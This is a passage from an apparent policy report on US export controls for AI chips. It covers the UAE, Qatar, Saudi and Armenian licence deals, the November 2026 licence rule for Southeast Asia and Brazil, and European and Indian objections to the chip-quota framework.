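Concentrating the chips on one campus makes them easier to inspect and connect, but harder to defend, because an attacker knows exactly where they are. Chillers, transformers and power lines are difficult to hide, and a drone that damages them can stop thousands of undamaged chips. Spreading the chips across several sites would reduce the loss from one strike, but there would be more places to guard and audit.

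The attacks are a serious argument against putting irreplaceable computing in the Gulf, but a weaker one against putting any computing there. Companies can keep copies of models and data elsewhere, and ordinary cloud work can move if another region has room. A company halfway through training a large model on hundreds of thousands of chips would have far fewer places to move that work. For the UAE, the attacks strengthen the case for American involvement. The US government has more reason to help defend a site full of American companies' equipment, though that equipment also gives Iran more reason to attack the site.

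### What Abu Dhabi decides and Washington can withdraw

The UAE still decides where data centres go, how they get electricity and how public agencies use their own computing, within the American limits on end use. It trades freely with China in most other fields and has kept Huawei in its telecoms networks. These powers are substantial, and most come from control of the site.

The UAE has much less control over the operator and the supply. American companies are to receive most of the chips. Emirati officials had long worried about the Cloud Act of 2018, the American law on customer data that US companies hold abroad. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* traces G42's secure systems partly to that worry. If G42 becomes an American company, the law could apply to it too. The UAE would then have secured chips for G42, its national champion, by giving the US government legal authority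 over the company.

American ownership would remove the April deadline and make a refusal politically harder, but the US government could still stop the next shipment. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership "converts a licence into a property right". The eight American companies also depend on a list that BIS can amend. BIS issued the July rule without public notice or comment, and it could remove companies from the list in the same way.

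The UAE has firmer protection under its nuclear agreement, which includes an equal-terms clause, than under the published chip framework, which has no such clause. If Saudi Arabia wins easier chip conditions, the UAE can only ask for the same.

If G42's permission lapses in April 2027, the company will keep the chips it has but need a licence for every new order.

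## Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Armenia

The UAE obtained its chips alongside investment pledges and wartime cooperation. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Armenia have also received chip approvals as part of wider deals with the United States. Saudi Arabia and Qatar offered mainly investment, while American negotiators wanted Armenia to make peace with Azerbaijan.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The U.S. Commerce Department agreed in its deal with the Qatari government to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its announcement, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Exporters still need licences because Qatar is in Country Group D, but the department has in effect promised to grant them.

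The department did not define an "advanced chip". It had stated the 2025 allowances for Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 in GB300 equivalents, which fixes the amount of computing power. If officials count Qatar's chips without adjusting for performance, QAI could get more computing power from its 100,000 by waiting for newer models. Even if all 300,000 were GB300s, they would have about 23 times the processing performance of the basic quota that Biden's framework would have given Qatar. Based on the estimates for Israel's plan, they would draw 675 to 990 megawatts.

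It is also unclear who may own the American share. Dow Jones describes data centres "owned by" American companies, while the department says "operated by". Under the department's wording, a Qatari fund could own a building and its chips while an American company ran them.

Qatar's quota applies to the whole country, so once it has received 300,000 chips, any further sale to any buyer needs a new decision in Washington. The 200,000-chip threshold in the withdrawn draft rule, as Bloomberg described it, applied to each company separately. A company that owned more than 200,000 chips in a country would have faced extra conditions, but three companies with 190,000 each could have installed 570,000 without involving the host government. Qatar's government is involved from the start, however many chips each company owns.

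A quota also makes buyers compete for chips. If one American cloud company took 150,000, the others would have to share the remaining 50,000. The department did not explain who would divide the allowance. QAI is to get a third of Qatar's total, compared with the fifth of the UAE's total reported for G42.

The security requirements cover who may enter the halls, who may log in remotely and who may become a customer. Know-your-customer rules require an operator to find out who a customer is before selling to it. They are the main defence against a Chinese company that rents through a front company, because guards and passwords do not stop a customer the operator has accepted.

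The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis". The department did not say whether BIS would rely on visits, operators' reports or a shared system like the one G42 is testing. American operators could lose a lot of business at home if they broke the rules, so independent checks matter most at state-owned QAI. A promise by Qatar to admit inspectors and prosecute offenders would be valuable there, but the announcement mentions none, even though the agreement is with the Qatari government.

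It also does not make the chips formally conditional on investment. It refers to a May 2025 agreement between President Trump and Qatar on wider economic ties, including investment in the United States. The department values that agreement at $1.2 trillion or more, which is over five times Qatar's annual output, so the figure is a poor guide to how much Qatar will invest, or when. The department gave no ratio like the dollar-for-dollar term reported for the UAE.

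Qatar and the United States soon widened the bargain. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026) reported on 25 November that the two governments had signed an AI partnership to ease access to technology and encourage two-way investment, and a memorandum on minerals. Without the full chip terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a failure in one of these areas would affect the others, what penalty QAI would face for a breach, or whether Qatar could contest it.

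### Saudi Arabia and Humain

The United States approved chip exports to Saudi Arabia a day after the two governments announced a much larger set of agreements. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House on 18 November 2025 and raised the kingdom's investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The two governments signed a defence agreement and a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, and announced that they had finished negotiating nuclear cooperation. The next day, the U.S. Department of Commerce presented the approvals for Humain and G42 as following "landmark" AI partnerships with their governments.

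The White House described the Saudi partnership, in very general terms, as a memorandum that would give the kingdom access to American systems while protecting American technology from foreign influence. The detailed security and reporting duties fall on Humain, because the Commerce Department attached them to the company's export approval. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, and the crown prince chairs it. Its promises therefore have political support at the top of the state but do not legally bind the state, much like G42's.

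The American announcements of November 2025 described no Saudi equivalent of the UAE's Regulated Technology Environment.

Humain planned to install far more chips than its approval covered. That same week, Humain and Nvidia announced that Humain would install up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. Humain also agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia with Elon Musk's company xAI. On the Israeli estimates, that site alone could hold 150,000 to 220,000 chips. The approved chips, equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, would use less than a quarter of the site's power.

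An approval of this kind caps purchases but does not show how many chips Humain has received. Humain also lacks the licence-free status that G42 gained in July 2026. Saudi Arabia remains in Group D, so Humain needs US government permission for anything beyond its allowance. Most of its expansion in the kingdom depends on decisions that the US government had not yet made in November 2025.

### Armenia's data centre and the peace talks

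Armenia and Azerbaijan fought for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region with a mostly Armenian population that Azerbaijan fully recaptured in 2023. On 8 August 2025 their leaders met President Trump in Washington, and their foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty. Armenia and the United States signed a memorandum on AI and semiconductors the same day.

The chips are for Firebird, an American company with a data centre near the Armenian town of Hrazdan. Firebird received its first export licence in November 2025, as ARKA's *Firebird secures US government license to import NVIDIA chips to Armenia* (2025) reported, and announced an initial investment of $500 million. In February 2026, during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan, the company announced a licence for 41,000 more GB300s, according to Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*.

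The centre opened on 8 August 2026, exactly a year after the summit. Its first phase has more than 6,000 Blackwell chips and a capacity of 18 megawatts, according to JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips*. Xinhua's *Flagship AI factory opens in Armenia* (2026) reported Nvidia's statement that Firebird planned to have more than 70,000 chips in Armenia by the end of 2027. JAMnews gives a target of more than 100,000. The two announced licences cover about 47,000, so even the lower target probably needs another American approval.

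In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that American negotiators had used the promise of wider chip approval to help secure the preliminary peace agreement. The report relies mainly on people involved in the talks, according to Armenpress' *Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan*. Officials have confirmed parts of the report.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
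|---|---|
| Negotiators offered wider chip approval as an inducement | Unnamed people involved in the talks |
| A plan for the peace process included licences for Firebird | A June 2025 document by the team of US envoy Steve Witkoff, cited by the Journal |
| The Nvidia offer was a very important piece of the puzzle | Kristina Kvien, US ambassador to Armenia at the time, on the record |
| The AI memorandum was among the "peace dividends" offered to Armenia | The spokesperson of Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, on the record |
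| The memorandum would bring Firebird's project to life | Pashinyan, in February 2026 |
| Washington approved 41,000 more chips after the summit | Firebird's announcement, with Vance publicly confirming the approval |

Kvien's remark, reported in Aravot's *Wall Street Journal. ԱՄՆ-ն Nvidia-ի առաջատար AI չիպերի հասանելիության խոստումն օգտագործել է* (2026), comes closest to official confirmation of the main claim. Ostiller's *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Ppart of Azerbaijan Peace Deal* (2026) reports that she had also asked Commerce Department officials whether they could authorise the sale.

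The Armenian government's word "dividend" suggests a reward that followed peace, while the Journal's version describes an inducement offered beforehand. The June document supports the Journal's version because it predates the summit. But Armenia and Azerbaijan announced in March 2025 that they had agreed on the treaty's text, so an offer made in June could not have shaped its terms. The offer may have helped Pashinyan go to Washington and defend the agreement at home. According to JAMnews, American officials thought he needed visible economic gains to offset the political damage. Senator Steve Daines called the chips "a crucial political win" for him.

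Azerbaijan received no comparable chip licence. Trump suspended restrictions on American aid to it, and a partnership charter signed in February 2026 mentions AI data centres without naming a company or a number of chips. Hikmet Hajiyev, an aide to Azerbaijan's president, told the Journal, "We won the war and also wanted to achieve peace." By his account, the chips influenced only one side, and the agreement might have come without them.

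Armenia's promises about the chips are mostly statements of intent. Under the memorandum, published in Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S*, Armenia and the United States intend to strengthen export controls, prevent diversion of AI resources and work towards improving Armenia's status under American export rules. The memorandum creates no legal rights or obligations, and either government can end the cooperation with 60 days' notice.

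The broader *Charter on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (Embassy of Armenia to the United States, 2026) followed in May 2026. In it, the United States says it intends to work with Armenia's border guards and its State Revenue Committee, which runs customs, on enforcing export controls. These agencies would have to stop any shipment of stolen chips. The charter also looks forward to the signing of the peace treaty, which was still unsigned in September 2026, but neither the charter nor the memorandum makes Firebird's chip supply depend on the signing.

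The licence itself could contain such a condition. *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* (Constantin, 2026) points out that nobody has published the licence's terms or explained what would happen to it if the agreement failed.

### When a licence pays for something else

Supporters argue that these bargains build trust. Rev Lebaredian, a senior Nvidia executive of Armenian descent, told the Journal that the company's presence in Armenia helped create the conditions for peace. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that view, but it has some basis. A host that expects more chips has a reason to keep its promises, and regular work with American customs experts could make Armenia a safer destination. Washington can also offer licences without a new law or public money.

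The favour may have little to do with the security risk. Armenia belongs to a customs union with Russia and borders Iran, and peace with Azerbaijan changes neither fact. If 41,000 chips were safe near Hrazdan, a licensing officer could have approved them without the summit, and if they weren't, the initialled treaty did little to stop smuggling. The treaty did reduce the risk of a war damaging the site, and the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that this risk matters.

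The Gulf's investment pledges are even less connected to security, and the objection to the investment condition in the 2026 draft rule applies to them too.

Treating a licence as a reward also makes it harder to enforce. If BIS discovered that 500 of Firebird's chips had disappeared, it would normally stop further deliveries. But that would also take away Pashinyan's clearest evidence that peace had benefited Armenia, so American diplomats would have good reason to ask for patience. In a similar case in Qatar, officials might hesitate for fear of losing a large investment.

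The opposite danger is that the US government stops deliveries for reasons unrelated to how the host has treated the chips, much as it stopped F-35 deliveries to Turkey.

Constantin asks whether the Commerce Department can legally tie a licence to a diplomatic result. The department has not commented publicly on the question. Tying a licence to ending a war, as in Armenia's case, is probably easier to defend under the 2018 export control act than tying one to investment, because ending a war is plainly foreign policy.

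On balance, the trust argument is stronger for Armenia's customs cooperation than for the Gulf's investment pledges. But the argument depends on whether officials would have accepted the same safeguards from a country that offered nothing else. The governments could let others judge this by publishing the security terms, without revealing prices or customers' names.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

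A group agreement could separate security rules from these individual bargains. One possible forum is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative launched in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips. Its founding declaration, quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, offers trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology. The members also intend to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology from countries of concern.

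The group grew quickly. Qatar and the UAE were the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, announced at a June 2026 summit that the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined. He said five more countries would follow, bringing the total to 22. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

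According to Bean, the main criticisms are that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. A chip host would probably care most that it is non-binding, because an offer of access to trusted partners does not oblige Washington to approve a particular order or to treat two members alike.

The San Francisco Declaration is a narrower agreement within Pax Silica. The United States and nine partners, including Israel, the UAE and Qatar, signed it on 15 November 2026. It sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure in AI supply chains are sensitive and need protection, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It also proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

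A shared definition would let hosts write similar rules for their data centres, and a company operating in both Qatar and the UAE might need only one system for checking customers. If the working groups agreed on minimum safeguards, a host could also see whether Washington was asking more of it than of its neighbours. Hosts would still have to negotiate for the chips. Qatar had belonged to Pax Silica for months when it signed the San Francisco Declaration, but its allowance came eight days later in a separate deal with the Commerce Department.

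## Southeast Asia and Brazil under the November 2026 rule

A week before Qatar received its negotiated quota, the United States imposed new licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, without an agreement with any of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS issued it as an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the public comments on it, with comments due by 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 export control act to skip the usual notice, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The five governments therefore had no formal chance to object before the rule applied to their data centres.

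### Two licence requirements

The rule has two main parts. One depends on where the chips go, and the other on who uses them.

| | Chips for the five countries | Computing for restricted customers |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Data centres anywhere |
| What needs a licence | Sending advanced chips there, or transferring them inside the country | Supplying chips to a site that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or starting to provide it later |
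| Main exemption | Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reports | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media |

The threshold in total processing performance (TPP) equals the performance of about 200 GB300s. An operator in the Malaysian state of Johor with 10,000 GB300s would therefore need a licence to rent 250 of them to a Chinese company, even though that is only 2.5% of the site. American export law often exempts foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption does not apply here, so building the chips into a foreign server does not exempt them.

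The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to review applications under the second requirement case by case, so it is not a ban. Data centres that already served such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because the licence must be granted by that date, meeting the deadline depends partly on how fast officials work. Operators must also investigate any direct or indirect ownership of their customers by people from the restricted countries.

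The rule also affects countries that want to design their own chips. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, and therefore controlled, unless the designer can show otherwise. BIS gave designers in places that now need a licence fewer ways to show this. Malaysia agreed in 2025 to pay Arm, a British chip design company, $250 million over ten years to help local firms create chips. Those firms may now find it harder to get their most advanced designs made.

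### The evidence of diversion

BIS describes the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" in its background section. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not present the evidence for each country or show that new licences would work better than enforcing the existing controls.

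Most of the public evidence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. The rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). By 24 November, BIS had also added Megaspeed and six other companies in the region to the Entity List.

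The reports about Megaspeed describe two different problems. Indonesian officials raided its local subsidiary in an inquiry requested by the FBI and found empty server racks, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there. The New York Times reported that another subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the local conglomerate YTL. If that report is right, the concern in Johor was the customer, since the location of the chips was known. Requiring a licence for each shipment might have helped in Indonesia, but only a rule on remote access would cover the Johor arrangement.

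Even in Indonesia, a licence might not have worked, because a buyer willing to deceive a supplier may also deceive BIS. But officials would have seen the buyer's name before the shipment and could have asked for proof that the site was real.

Sales figures alone are poor evidence of diversion. Customers that Nvidia billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in its 2025 financial year. Singapore's government said that chips delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the figures differ because multinational companies often pay through Singapore for goods that go elsewhere. The case for including Brazil is the hardest to assess, since none of the seven companies is Brazilian and the public accounts of Megaspeed's network concern Asia.

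### Malaysia's permit and its trade agreement

Malaysia had been trying to satisfy Washington for more than a year. In March 2025 its trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked it to track every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. On 4 July Bloomberg reported that American officials had drafted a rule restricting AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia announced that high-performance American AI chips needed a permit for export, transshipment or transit.

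The permit rule relies on Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Exporters must give at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that somebody will misuse an item, even one that is not on the control list. The ministry said the rule would close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. A breach is an offence under Malaysian law, so Malaysian police can investigate it.

However, the permit covers only chips that leave Malaysia. A company could lawfully import chips, install them in Johor and rent them to a Chinese customer, as Speedmatrix reportedly did. The permit also relies on exporters to apply, which smugglers would not do. In November 2026, sixteen months after the announcement, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips that had entered the country. Some of those chips may have left before the permit existed, but the ministry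 evidently lacked a complete record.

Malaysia made a broader promise on 26 October 2025, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to align with American export controls, keep its companies from undermining them, and cooperate on restricting business with companies on the Entity List. This government-to-government promise covers technology in general. In return, the United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted some products, but it did not promise a supply of chips.

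The agreement caused a fierce argument in Malaysia. Former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad said the country had given up its independence, and opposition politicians attacked a clause requiring it to match certain American import restrictions imposed on security grounds. The government answered that the clause applied only to concerns both countries shared, and that Malaysia would act through its own laws. This was a fair reading of the import clause, but it was less reassuring about export controls, which the US government writes alone and can change in a week.

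The agreement had not taken effect by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia its main reason to sign. BIS may therefore not have regarded Malaysia's promises as binding. Still, Malaysia had created a permit, signed a commitment to align and helped with investigations, and it ended up under the same requirement as Brazil, which had done none of this at American request. The permit may have helped delay the restrictions drafted in 2025, but it did not prevent them.

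### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore relied on its criminal courts. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to suppliers about who would use the servers they supplied. The cases involved about $390 million. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the American companies Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to firms in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. He said the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that investigators were trying to find out whether Malaysia was their final destination.

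The prosecutors charged fraud because breaching an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Ministers have said that Singapore enforces export controls agreed by many countries and does not have to enforce another country's unilateral ones, though it expects companies to take them into account. The fraud charge therefore protects the supplier from deception and supports American policy only incidentally.

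This approach can deter smugglers, since the offence carries up to 20 years in prison, but it only works when someone has lied. If a Singaporean company had openly told its supplier that it would rent chips to a Chinese firm, and the supplier had agreed, prosecutors would have had no false statement to charge. The new American rule covers such a deal, but Singapore would need its own law to punish it.

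Singapore had also cooperated with American investigators. US agents and Singaporean officials carried out a check on Megaspeed in June 2025, according to the newspaper that published Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Singapore was put on the list despite this cooperation, its free trade agreement with the United States, in place since 2004, and its founding membership of Pax Silica.

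### No published way off the list

According to the rule's summary, the commerce secretary may add any country to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The summary sets no test that a government could meet to get its country removed, such as a required number of inspections or prosecutions.

Listed countries could still get relief, because BIS can amend its own regulations. In July 2026 it moved the UAE out of Country Group D after a long negotiation. A listed government could use the comment period to argue for removal, or propose a separate deal. But it would be asking for a favour, and it might not know whom to ask, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS issued. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that BIS had always written its own rules before.

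The January 2025 framework, which the rule repealed, had at least given all five governments a published way to double their quotas. The new system has no country quota, so BIS could approve many more chips than the framework would have allowed, or very few.

The penalties for a host government are clearer than the rewards. BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under American export rules. The department may also put foreign companies on the Entity List. Import restrictions could worry the government of an exporting country such as Malaysia more than any loss of chips. The summary does not define "tolerate", so a government with honest but overworked customs officers cannot be sure it will avoid these penalties.

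### How the five governments responded

**Malaysia**'s trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told the country's companies on 18 November to comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia had said before the rule that it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling, as Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. On 24 November, the trade ministry said that the country's investment agency would advise data centres not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies on the US Entity List, Tan reports. This advice would not have the force of law. The ministry also said that Malaysia would not be used "as a channel to circumvent export controls".

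**Singapore** defended its reputation, with a government spokesperson calling it "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" and saying that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. The government was also discussing the details with American officials and the likely impact with affected companies. The spokesperson conceded nothing about the risk of diversion, but did not challenge the American right to make the rule.

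**Thailand** was equally cooperative. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, said Thailand had prepared for the rule and would examine data centres more closely. "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment," she told CNBC.

**Indonesia** said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its possible effects on operations and investment. This was a cautious reply from a government that had already helped more than most, since its police had taken part in the Megaspeed investigation.

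**Brazil** received much less attention. Ang's report described the rule as covering four Southeast Asian countries and left Brazil out. Brazil nevertheless has a large project at stake. In December 2025 TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced plans to invest more than 200 billion reais in a data centre in the state of Ceará. The exemption for recommender systems may cover much of TikTok's computing there, but it does not remove the separate licence requirement for sending chips to Brazil. Brazil's Congress could refuse to approve the agreement when the United States wanted restricted areas at Alcântara, but it has no vote on an American export rule.

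The four Asian governments had good reason not to protest loudly. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) notes that the region has attracted billions of dollars in pledges from both American and Chinese technology companies. Malaysia alone has drawn nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. A public quarrel with Washington would have put the American money at risk as well as the Chinese money.

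### Easier terms for American operators

The exemption for American companies could push local firms out of the most profitable part of their own market. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company both want 20,000 chips for neighbouring sites in Johor, Microsoft's supplier doesn't need a licence under the five-country requirement, though it must file monthly reports. The Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for a licence, and the company may have to pay for an empty building while it waits.

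The difference affects bank lending. Executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled even before BIS released the rule. By November, 62 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were not yet operating. A local developer can reduce the risk by leasing its building to an American cloud company that brings its own chips. The host country would keep the construction work and the rent, but the American company would choose the customers and earn the cloud revenue. Tan's newspaper said in a headline that the curbs "tilt" the industry towards American giants.

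BIS justifies the licence requirement by the risk of diversion. It can defend the exemption on the same basis, since American operators would have a great deal to lose at home if they diverted chips. Local firms can still apply for licences. The exemption gives American operators no special right to serve Chinese companies, because the second requirement applies to all data centres, regardless of location or owner.

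This answer is good when the other buyer is an unknown shell company but weak when it is an established operator with years of clean records. A large Singaporean telecoms company or a Japanese cloud company does not qualify for the exemption, however good its security. BIS could have tested security directly, as it did in its 2024 scheme for data centres. It used nationality instead, which gave American companies a commercial advantage that the risk of diversion only partly explains.

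### A host country's own foreign customers

The second requirement raises a harder question about sovereignty. A Malaysian company selling computing to a Chinese company now needs American permission if the customer uses enough of it, even when the data centre is in Johor and Malaysian law governs the contract. Neither company is American, and Malaysia has no general ban on such sales. Many Malaysian projects depend on Chinese customers, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the rule may put those projects at risk. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit in data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026.

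BIS replies that the requirement is "a logical extension of existing controls". A supplier already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips went, and BIS argues that renting the same chips gives that company much the same benefit. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the CCP, said that China had exploited such loopholes for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

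The requirement is persuasive as policy. A Chinese company that trains a model in Johor can send it home over a network, so keeping the chips out of China achieves little if Chinese firms can rent thousands of them abroad. The requirement also does not affect small customers, such as a Chinese start-up that rents 20 chips for its Malaysian website, because they are far below the threshold.

The legal argument is weaker. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* records that, since BIS's 2009 opinion, data centres had been free to serve customers who could not have bought the chips. Operators borrowed money and signed contracts on that understanding. The "logical extension" is a change in the law because BIS took seventeen years to recognise it, and existing operators had reason to expect more than 90 days to adjust.

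A Malaysian operator that is denied a licence may never receive another American chip if it keeps serving the Chinese customer. If it stops, the customer could sue for breach of contract, and a Malaysian court would have to decide whether an American regulation excuses the operator. The Malaysian government could resolve this by passing its own law restricting remote access, which would protect the operator and be consistent with the government's promise in the trade agreement. But Malaysia's parliament would then have adopted an American restriction on Malaysia's trade with China, as the agreement's critics had predicted.

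## Europe and India

The November 2026 rule added neither India nor any European country to the licence list, so most buyers there can still receive advanced chips without a licence. European and Indian officials have reason to doubt that this will last. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India and 17 of the 27 EU states in the second tier of its chip framework. The Trump administration dropped the framework but later drafted a worldwide licence rule, and the president threatened to restrict chip exports over foreign taxes on American technology companies.

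### A single market in two tiers

Goods that lawfully enter one EU country can move to any other without customs checks, and a company from one can open a site in another on the same terms as local firms. The framework conflicted with both freedoms because it put only ten EU countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, in Tier 1. The other 17 included Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the three Baltic states, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

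A cloud company based in Madrid could therefore have bought chips without a licence for a site in Madrid, but not for one in Lisbon. A Polish company could not have used the exemption for a site in Berlin, because its headquarters were in a Tier 2 country. Moving servers by lorry from Germany to Poland would have counted as a re-export under American law, although there is no customs post at the border.

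On the day of the announcement, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

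Several governments were most annoyed that the ranking came without an explanation. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called it "incomprehensible" and said Washington had not told Poland beforehand, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Switzerland, which is outside the EU, was also in Tier 2. Its economics minister, Guy Parmelin, asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Swiss development (Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*). The Swiss government later hired the law firm Akin Gump to lobby in Washington for full access (Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*).

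The Portuguese press attributed the US restrictions on the country's chip purchases to its closeness to China, as in ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal's chip purchases*. The Chinese state has large holdings in Portuguese companies such as the power company EDP and the grid operator REN. But Portugal had in practice banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2023, going further than most EU members. If the shareholdings were the problem, the Portuguese government could have acted on them, but the US embassy did not confirm this to ECO, and its only answer was to submit comments.

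### How much the quotas would have hurt

The quotas would have caused little immediate damage. Portugal's national supercomputer, Deucalion, has about 130 graphics processors, against a quota of roughly 50,000. Some of the early alarm also came from dividing the quota among small orders, which did not count towards it. CH++'s *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential* calculated that Switzerland could import about 16,500 chips a year, and that its 20 largest companies would use 60% of them if each bought 500, but 500 chips would have been well within the small-order limit.

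The prospect of a quota may already have shifted data-centre investment from Portugal to Spain. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI Gigafactory* (2025) reported that Merlin Properties, a Spanish developer, had cut 72 megawatts from its planned data centre near Lisbon and added 78 megawatts in Madrid. ECO attributes this to the American restrictions, but the chief executive's quoted remarks give the figures without a reason, so the link is plausible but unproven. The Trump administration announced the end of the framework about a week after the article appeared.

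Under Portugal's later plans, a quota could quickly have become a real limit. The government wants to raise national computing capacity from about 60 megawatts in 2025 to between 700 and 1,000 megawatts by 2030, according to PLMJ's *Agenda Nacional de Inteligência Artificial*. A quota of the 2025 size would cover about 13,000 GB300s, which would draw only 30 to 43 megawatts, based on the estimates for Israel's plan.

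India complained about scale, because the framework gave every Tier 2 country the same basic quota. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, would have had the same allowance as Malta. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) summarises a meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts in April 2025. An executive from an American chip firm expected India to exceed its quota soon, partly because the quota would cover only about 17,000 next-generation chips. American cloud companies with a large presence in India could also have reached their limit, which was 7% of their worldwide computing power in any one country.

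The participants accepted the purpose of the rules but wanted the caps to reflect population, use of AI and "friendliness" to the United States. Basing caps on population would have favored India more than almost any other country.

The protests somewhat influenced the wording of the repeal. BIS said the framework would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to The Portugal News (2025). American industry also opposed the framework, so the protests were probably not decisive.

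### The $40 billion chip promise

On 21 August 2025 the EU and the United States published a statement on trade, the *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (European Commission, 2025). The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States", to keep technology from leaking to destinations of concern. In return, the United States would "endeavour to facilitate" the exports once the requirements were in place.

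None of this is legally binding, as the GMF, a transatlantic research institute, explains (GMF, 2025). At Bank of America's estimated price for the Saudi order, the pledged $40 billion would buy 1.0 to 1.1 million chips. The Commission hopes to support up to five "AI gigafactories", very large public-private data centres with about 100,000 chips each. The pledge would therefore buy about twice as many chips as all five would hold.

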